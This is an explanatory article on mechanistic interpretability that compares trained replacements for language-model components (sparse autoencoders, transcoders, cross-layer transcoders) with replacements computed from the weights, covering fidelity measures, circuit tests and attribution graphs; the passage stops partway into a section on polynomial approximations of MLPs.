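# Can replacements computed from a network's weights substitute for trained ones such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders?

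## What is being replaced, and with what?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most of this work concerns large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a given text to reach a prediction. Neither is labeled with what it represents, so researchers often swap one component of the network for a more readable object, called a replacement, and check that the network's predictions stay about the same.

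A trained replacement network is a network that researchers fit by gradient descent to a component's activations or input-output behaviour. The common types are the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs activations from a few active units, and the transcoder, which uses a few active units to approximate a component's output from its input. A weight-derived replacement is a formula, a set of matrix factors or a program that researchers compute from the component's own weights, without training a second network. If weight-derived replacements work, they could require less compute and stay closer to the original computation.

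### A transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, and sends it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that much of this research still uses, the vector has 768 entries. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write layer $k$ as two additions:

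$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

Each column of $H$ is the residual-stream vector of one token. The equations omit some details of real models, such as normalisation. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Because both add their output to the same running sum, a researcher can replace either one without changing the rest of the network.

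An attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. With the queries stacked in $Q$, the keys in $K$, and $d_k$ the length of a key, the head's attention matrix is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ when the head gathers information from other positions. Ladner and Althoff consider attention already readable. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, note that researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain anything faithfully, and they look for short programs to replace the matrix.

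The plain MLP, as Belrose and Rigg (2025) give it in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, for instance ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each hidden unit is a neuron. It reads the input along one row of $W_1$, passes the result through $\phi$, and writes along one column of $W_2$. Many recent models use a gated variant instead:

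$$f(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big]$$

$\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, so a gated neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. If $\sigma$ were the identity, the layer would be a quadratic polynomial in $x$, which is partly why polynomials are natural candidates for replacing it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

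An MLP is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some properties' directions must overlap, and measuring one of these properties picks up interference from others.

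Sharing works well when properties are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through the smallest case, in which two independent properties, each present with probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as the first property and the negative part as the second errs only when both are present, which has probability $p^2$. With $p = 0.05$, it recovers about 95 percent of the variance of each property, while the best linear decoder recovers 50 percent however rare the properties are.

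A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If it stores two properties along perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to its two neurons, both neurons respond to both properties, but the directions don't overlap and a rotation separates them. With or without superposition, single neurons are poor units for analysis, and they are even worse for tracing a circuit, a small set of units that together account for some behaviour. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that the directions SAEs find typically combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit through them becomes intractably large or fails to separate what holds for one input from what holds in general. They therefore replaced the MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. Each unit is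 a feature that reads from one direction and writes to another.

Recent work has weakened the case against neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the strongest neuron activations for each token and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In an automated test of whether a unit responds to one recognisable thing, these units scored about as well as transcoder features when tested on their highest activations, but worse when tested across the whole range. So some of the polysemanticity that led researchers to replace neurons may occur mainly at weaker activations.

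### Six grades of evidence

Methods described as weight-based often use more than the weights, so a fair comparison has to note what else each one uses.

At one end are methods that need no text at all. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices with many zeros. The zero-data variant of their method (SWD) searches for the factors that bring $AB$ as close to $W$ as possible. The default version also takes calibration data, a small sample of the activations $h$ that enter the matrix when the model processes ordinary text, and minimises the error in the matrix's output:

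$$\mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big[(W-AB)^\top G\,(W-AB)\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[h^\top h]$$

The matrix $G$ records which input directions carry most of the activity in practice. The zero-data variant sets $G$ to the identity, which treats all directions alike. On an MLP output matrix of GPT-2 Small, the zero-data factors approximated the weights more closely than the calibrated factors did (a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415), but the calibrated factors harmed the model's predictions less. Both sets of factors had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix.

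A method can also use only the mean and covariance of the inputs. For a single matrix, calibration adds only this information, since the mean and covariance of $h$ determine $G$. For an MLP, the rest of the distribution also matters because of the nonlinearity. To handle this, Belrose and Rigg assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, which gives the best-fitting polynomial a closed form, an explicit formula with no iterative fitting. Their experiments did not always keep to the mean and covariance. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the exact quadratic for a realistic mixture took too much computation, so they started with a simpler Gaussian fit and fine-tuned it by gradient descent. Having a closed form is therefore separate from needing no data, since the polynomials require input statistics, while zero-data SWD requires none but relies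 on an iterative search.

Some researchers train the decomposition itself. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, using text and gradient descent to find a split in which few pieces matter on any one input. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is hard to classify because the pieces are parts of the original weights, but VPD also trains a function to estimate which pieces matter. It therefore requires much of the computation that a trained replacement does.

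A transcoder is a separate network trained to match an MLP's outputs, and its weights have no other connection to the MLP's. Hayes and colleagues based their programs on an attention head's observed behaviour. They recorded the head's attention matrices on sample texts, asked a language model to write Python functions that reproduce the patterns from the text alone, and kept the best ones. The head's weights play no direct part in writing the program.

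### Measuring fidelity

Three measures recur in this literature. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the component's output $y$ with the replacement's output $\hat{y}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average output. Zero is perfect, 1 is no better than always giving the average, and values above 1 are possible. The CE delta looks at the end of the network instead: it is the rise in the model's next-token cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. The KL divergence, $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, measures how far the altered model's probabilities $q$ lie from the original's $p$, whatever the true next token is.

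A small example shows how FVU can disagree with KL divergence and the CE delta. A component has two output entries. The first is $+3$ or $-3$ and the second is $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally likely, so the variances are 9 and 1. Only the second entry affects later layers. The log-odds of "cat" against "dog" as the next token are twice its value, so the probability of "cat" is either 0.88 or 0.12. A replacement that gets the second entry exactly right but always outputs 0 for the first has an FVU of 0.9, which is close to useless by that measure. The model's predictions do not change, however, so the KL divergence and the CE delta are zero. If a replacement instead gets the first entry right and always outputs 0 for the second, its FVU is only 0.1, but the altered model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 every time. The KL divergence is then 0.33 (using natural logs), and the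 CE delta is the same if the original model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

CE delta can also miss changes in a model's predictions, because gains can cancel losses. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 on two occasions, while the altered model gives it 0.4 on the first and 0.625 on the second. The CE delta is exactly zero, though the average KL divergence is about 0.03.

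The same split appears in a real model, Google's open Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that an MLP cut down to its strongest neuron activations had an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. They then trained a single linear map to correct its output. This brought KL below that of transcoders, but FVU remained substantially higher than theirs. Extra terms lowered FVU but did not improve KL. They conclude that part of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on KL, whereas transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction.

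Shi and colleagues describe another instance, from Braun and colleagues (2024). An SAE trained on reconstruction had 593 features near one high-variance direction, while an SAE with a training target further downstream had two. Past the first token, replacing that direction's values with those from other inputs barely changed the model's output. A low-variance component can also have a large effect on the output. In one proprietary model, Gurnee and colleagues isolated a component that accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance of the vectors that represent concepts. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. Shi and colleagues found no replication of that result.

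All of these figures are averages over some sample of inputs, and a good average does not limit how large the error can be on a particular input. Ladner and Althoff ask for a stricter guarantee that bounds the largest error in any output entry over a whole set of inputs, such as all versions of a sentence that differ only in synonyms.

### Same outputs, same computation

A replacement is behaviourally faithful if the altered model gives the same outputs as the original, and mechanistically faithful if it reaches those outputs by the same computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list and you can't tell from the list which one ran. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example of mechanistic unfaithfulness. It tests cross-layer transcoders,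 whose features write to the outputs of their own and all later MLP layers, on a small model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. The transcoders could match the original outputs while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that left out the intermediate steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that when a replacement has a different mathematical form from the network, researchers struggle to use what they learn from it to edit the weights predictably or to say how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Shi and colleagues accordingly set a higher standard for mechanistic faithfulness than for substitution. A mechanistically faithful account must predict the effects, both inside the network and on its outputs, of interventions not used to fit it.

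A weight-derived replacement does not automatically meet this standard. Yan and colleagues built one factorisation of a GPT-2 matrix from a random orthogonal matrix. It reproduces the original weights exactly, but its directions are random, so nobody would take them for the model's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition parameter-faithful when its parts add up to the weights. They also require mechanistic faithfulness, which means that on a given input, the parts that matter must be enough to produce the output no matter which of the other parts remain.

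### Testing a circuit

Sufficiency and necessity are the two standard tests of a circuit. Sufficiency asks whether the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left working. Necessity asks whether the behaviour suffers when the circuit alone stops working. To switch a unit off, Yan and colleagues fix its activation at its average value, so that the unit keeps its usual level but carries no information about the current input. Let $Q$ be the model's average score for correct answers minus its average score for wrong ones. Then, for a set of units $S$,

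$$\mathrm{Suff}(S) = \frac{Q(\text{only } S \text{ on})}{Q(\text{all on})}, \qquad \mathrm{NecDrop}(S) = Q(\text{all on}) - Q(\text{only } S \text{ off})$$

If the margin is 4.0 with every unit working, 3.6 with only the circuit and 1.0 without it, sufficiency is 0.9 and the necessity drop is 3.0. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it may be sufficient but not necessary if a second group of units can do the same job. The full set of units passes trivially, so results mean little without the circuit's size, which Yan and colleagues count in both units and nonzero connections.

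These scores also compare a circuit with the replacement, not with the original model, so a circuit could score perfectly even if the replacement is poor. Yan and colleagues therefore generally compare circuits only between replacements whose cross-entropy differs by at most 0.001 before any units are turned off.

### What would count as a substitute

A weight-derived replacement might count as a substitute for a trained one if it has the same fidelity, measured by KL divergence or CE delta. It might instead have to yield the same explanations, so that a researcher would name the same concepts and steps. Or it might only have to be as useful for some task, such as detecting a topic or editing a behaviour.

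A replacement can reproduce a network's weights accurately without giving a short explanation of them. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, reproduces a weight matrix without error, but each of its parts connects to almost every input and output dimension. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, whether neurons can substitute for transcoders depends on what "substitute" means. With the linear correction, neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence. They also matched or exceeded all eight transcoders tested at detecting named properties from a few units. But in a test on 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such phrases, so some of the transcoder's additional explanations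 may describe the training text better than they describe the model.

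## How do trained replacement networks work?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders share the same basic design. An encoder turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of feature activations, a sparsity rule sets most of them to zero, and a decoder adds up one vector for each feature still active. The two differ in what the encoder receives and what the decoder has to match, which determines whether the trained network can replace a component.

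### Sparse autoencoders

In the form that Dunefsky and colleagues use, an SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per feature, and there are usually far more features than entries in $x$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, and its dot product with $x$ determines how strongly the feature activates. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder vector, which is multiplied by that activation and added to the output. For the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might reconstruct the activation vector from a feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports.

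Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Without the second term the task would be trivial. Two features per entry of $x$, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, are enough to copy the vector exactly, and the copy would be no easier to read than the original. What researchers really want to keep small is the number of active features, often written $L_0$. They penalise the sum instead because a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

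The sum is an imperfect stand-in for the number of active features because it penalises a strong activation more than a weak one. Many newer networks therefore use other rules, such as TopK or JumpReLU. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. JumpReLU leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

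### Why a transcoder can replace an MLP

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but $x$ is now the input to an MLP and the target is the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

A researcher can instead attach an SAE to the MLP's output $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. The SAE takes $y$ as input and describes it in terms of features, so the MLP still has to run first. A transcoder takes $x$ as input, so it can replace the MLP. An SAE's CE delta therefore measures how much of the MLP's output the reconstruction lost, while a transcoder's measures how well a different network substitutes for the MLP.

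The difference between SAEs and transcoders matters most for circuits. A path between SAE features on either side of an MLP still runs through the MLP's neurons, so the strength of the connection depends on the input. For example, let a neuron's output be $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations of two earlier features. If $x_2 = 0$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 leaves $y$ at 0. If $x_2 = 1$, the same change raises $y$ from 0 to 1. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one text in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. From that experiment alone, we couldn't tell whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do.

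Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found that a transcoder was more accurate than an SAE in a small language model, even though predicting $y$ from $x$ looks harder than rebuilding $y$ from itself. The model's MLPs allow only 8 of their 8,192 neurons to be active for each token, so every MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors, which is exactly the structure that an SAE assumes. The researchers trained the SAE and the transcoder on the same layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, against 0.038 for the SAE. They then matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar decoder vector. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

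That transcoder had an advantage because it shared the MLP's mathematical form. It still did better when Korznikov and colleagues gave both networks sparsity rules that differ from the MLP's. However, a similarity of 0.709 is well short of a match, and both methods are less suited to ordinary MLPs, where many neurons are active at once.

### How one feature affects another

Feature $i$ in an early layer's transcoder has a decoder vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer's transcoder has an encoder vector $e_j$. The activation of feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x' + b_j)$, where $x'$ is the input to the later MLP and $b_j$ is the feature's bias.

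Because every sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, $x'$ is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector with which the token enters the model) and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. The early MLP therefore contributes $e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ to the number inside the ReLU. If the early transcoder is accurate, its output can stand in for the MLP's. Leaving out the constant bias,

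$$e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; e_j \cdot \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i \;=\; \sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Feature $i$ contributes $z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to the pre-activation of feature $j$. The activation $z_i(x)$ changes with the text, while the dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues call these the input-dependent and input-invariant terms. The contribution carries over to feature $j$'s activation only when feature $j$ is active. The derivation ignores normalisation.

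For example, let the residual stream have three entries. Early feature A writes $(1, 0, 1)$, early feature B writes $(0, 2, 0)$, and later feature C reads along $(2, -1, 0)$. The fixed terms are

$$(1,0,1)\cdot(2,-1,0) = 2, \qquad (0,2,0)\cdot(2,-1,0) = -2$$

Suppose only A and B contribute to C, through connections of $2$ and $-2$ that are the same on every text. On a text where A has activation 3 and B has activation 1, A contributes $6$ and B contributes $-2$, so C has activation 4. On another text, where A has activation 0.5 and B has activation 1, the contributions are $1$ and $-2$, so C stays off.

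These fixed terms come from the transcoders' weights, which gradient descent fitted to the behaviour of the two MLPs. The MLPs' own weights do not appear in them. Training another pair of transcoders with a different $\lambda$ would generally produce different features and connections, even for the same model. Dunefsky and colleagues describe their method as weights-based circuit analysis, but the transcoders are trained rather than computed from the model's weights. A large fixed term can also connect two features that never activate on the same text.

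The model's own weights do enter elsewhere. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings gives the direct effect of every word in the vocabulary on that feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, the highest scores went to word fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. Attention heads also connect features at different tokens. If a head at token $t$ gives token $s$ the weight $A_{ts}$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ describes what the head does to the vectors it moves, the contribution of feature $i$ becomes

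$$z_i(x_s)\;A_{ts}\;\big(e_j^\top W_{OV}\,d_i\big)$$

The last factor, which combines transcoder weights with model weights, is also fixed. The attention weight $A_{ts}$ depends on the text, and Dunefsky and colleagues take it as given.

### The first transcoder results

Dunefsky and colleagues gave transcoders their first thorough test in 2024, after others had suggested the idea. They trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two open Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, the transcoders raised the model's loss no more than the SAEs did. The comparison may have favoured transcoders somewhat, because the researchers chose the learning rate for both by testing only transcoders.

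They also judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features by hand, without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, too small a difference to favour either. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

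Dunefsky and colleagues used the fixed terms to try to work out what randomly chosen features in a GPT-2 Small transcoder responded to, without reading any of the texts that activated them. One feature's connections led back to features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

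Results on a known circuit were more mixed. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small favours two-digit numbers above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 is important to this behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour remained when they kept only some of that layer's transcoder features or only some of its neurons. With fewer than 24 kept, features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised the probability of all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder did not restore the original model's performance.

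### Skip transcoders

For any fixed set of $k$ active features, a transcoder is a linear map of rank at most $k$ plus a constant, so its output can vary along at most $k$ independent directions. An ordinary ReLU MLP is also linear for a fixed set of active neurons, but it has many more active units and a much higher rank. The transcoder must use features to imitate this high-rank linear behaviour.

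Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, dealt with this by adding a separate matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The skip transcoder starts training with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the MLP's average output, so it initially outputs that average for every input.

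To compare transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs, Paulo and colleagues trained both on 8 billion tokens of text for each of four models. They then had Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples and use it to classify new ones. In the detection test, Llama predicts whether a text activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones where the feature is active. Random guessing gives about 50 percent on both tests. Each cell in the table lists the results in the order SAE / plain transcoder / skip transcoder. A dash means Paulo and colleagues reported no figure.

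| Model and number of active features | Fuzzing accuracy (%) | Detection accuracy (%) | Increase in cross-entropy loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, $k=32$ | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M, $k=64$ | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M, $k=32$ | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, $k=32$ | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
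| Gemma 2 2B, $k=32$ | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure in every model. Plain transcoders had clearer features than SAEs but increased the loss more, unlike in the 2024 experiments. Their loss was also worse with 64 active features than with 32, although extra features should make the fit easier. Variation between training runs may therefore explain some of the differences. On other tests, such as detecting properties like the sentiment or language of a text, SAEs and skip transcoders did about equally well.

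The interpretability scores cover only the features. Paulo and colleagues did not try to interpret $W_{\text{skip}}$, which is a dense matrix, so some of a skip transcoder's accuracy comes from a part that nobody has explained. The split into fixed and input-dependent terms still holds, because a signal that passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ is only multiplied by another fixed matrix. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing $W_{\text{skip}}$ with a linear approximation derived analytically from the MLP. If the two were close, a formula could supply this part of a skip transcoder without training.

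### Cross-layer transcoders

Separate transcoders for each layer often contain near-duplicates, because a concept that appears early can persist in the residual stream while several MLPs reinforce it. A circuit then contains a long chain of features that all represent the same thing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shorten these chains by letting one feature write to many layers. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that the features at layer $\ell$ read, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the approximation of that layer's MLP output, their CLT computes

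$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. All layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

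where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong activation costs hardly more than a moderate one. This brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path length from an input token to the output was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but some may be shortcuts that the original model does not take. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts.

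The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. With all the MLPs replaced at once, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. For Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 percent with 235 active features per token.

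### A replacement model for one prompt

A model that agrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining what the original did. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs, and the denominators by which its normalisation steps divide. They then replace the MLPs with the CLT and add whatever the CLT missed, separately for each layer and token:

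$$y^\ell = \hat{y}^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell, \qquad \varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

The error term $\varepsilon^\ell$ is a constant vector, and the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are frozen at their recorded values. The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that determine whether a feature is active, so the effects of earlier features on a later feature's input add up.

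This makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, a map of what contributed to the model's prediction on that prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens' embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$. Some routes go straight along the residual stream and others pass through attention heads. Because these depend on the frozen attention patterns, $w_{s \to t}$ as a whole holds only for this prompt. For a feature node, the incoming edges sum to its activation before the threshold.

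A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20 percent. They then group related features by hand.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph contains several parallel paths. One path computes the last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the original model, reversing the sign of their activations. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for a number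 ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last place should have given 92. The experiment supports separate paths for the last digit and for size, but it doesn't confirm every step of the arithmetic.

### What the error terms hide

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because its error terms add back whatever the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gets wrong. The output would match even if the CLT always output zero, since the error terms would then supply every MLP output, so the match is not evidence that the features explain anything.

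In the graph, an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards from the output ends if it reaches an error node. The node shows that something unexplained affected a later feature, but not what caused it. Because the error term is constant, the graph also can't show how the missing part of the MLP's computation would have changed with a different input.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. For one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and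 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the gap between the replacement scores, since losses compound along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step came from errors, a two-step path would keep 64 percent of its influence and a four-step path only 41 percent.

On unusual text, errors can prevent researchers from tracing the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

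### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

A graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". A known type of attention head makes this prediction by finding earlier occurrences of the current word and copying what came next. The graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it omits the step that matched one "Aunt" with the other.

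The loss is greater when the answer depends on knowledge. When asked what year World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. In the graph, this answer is traced to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which activates on the correct answer, but the graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found separate features that mark correct answers and showed by intervention that they matter, but how these features direct attention is still partly a guess. Their usual interventions don't show this, because they also freeze the attention patterns.

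Extending the graph to attention is difficult because an attention score depends on a product of two vectors, one from each of two tokens. Each contribution to the score would therefore come from a pair of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

### Current practice

Work from 2026 still uses both per-layer and cross-layer designs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in the Qwen-3 models using per-layer ReLU transcoders with 163,840 features each. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders on text and images for Gemma 3 4B, with 48 features active at a time. They kept error nodes in their graphs and had human experts turn the graphs into circuits. They ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. A successful intervention in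 this setup shows that a feature controls the replacement model, which is weaker evidence than an effect in the original model.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now train CLTs with public code. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a training library and used it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. They report that their CLTs explain about 70 to 80 percent of the variance in MLP outputs (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.3). Their graphs have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Both scores are higher than in Ameisen and colleagues' example, but the models and prompts differ.

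Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a high replacement score, since that is closer to what users of the graphs want. The results were unstable and noisy, so they continue to minimise reconstruction error. They also still freeze attention in their graphs.

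## How can an MLP be turned into a formula from its weights?

An MLP is already a formula, but a very long one, with 3,072 neurons in each layer of GPT-2 Small. For readability, researchers have approximated MLPs with low-degree polynomials. A linear approximation has one coefficient for each pair of an input and an output. A quadratic also has a coefficient for every product of two inputs, so it can express that an output depends on two things being present together.

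### Expanding around a point

A Taylor expansion gives a polynomial that matches a function's value and derivatives at one point. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, used Taylor expansions to convert whole networks with several hidden layers. Each neuron in the first layer receives a linear combination $u$ of the inputs, and its activation function $g$ becomes

$$g(u) \approx g(0) + g'(0)\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}g''(0)\,u^2 + \dots$$

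Multiplying this out gives a polynomial in the original inputs. The next layer receives weighted sums of these polynomials, so the same step can be repeated up to the output. The degrees multiply across layers, so four hidden layers with a cubic at each give a polynomial of degree 81. Morala and colleagues therefore drop all terms above a chosen degree.

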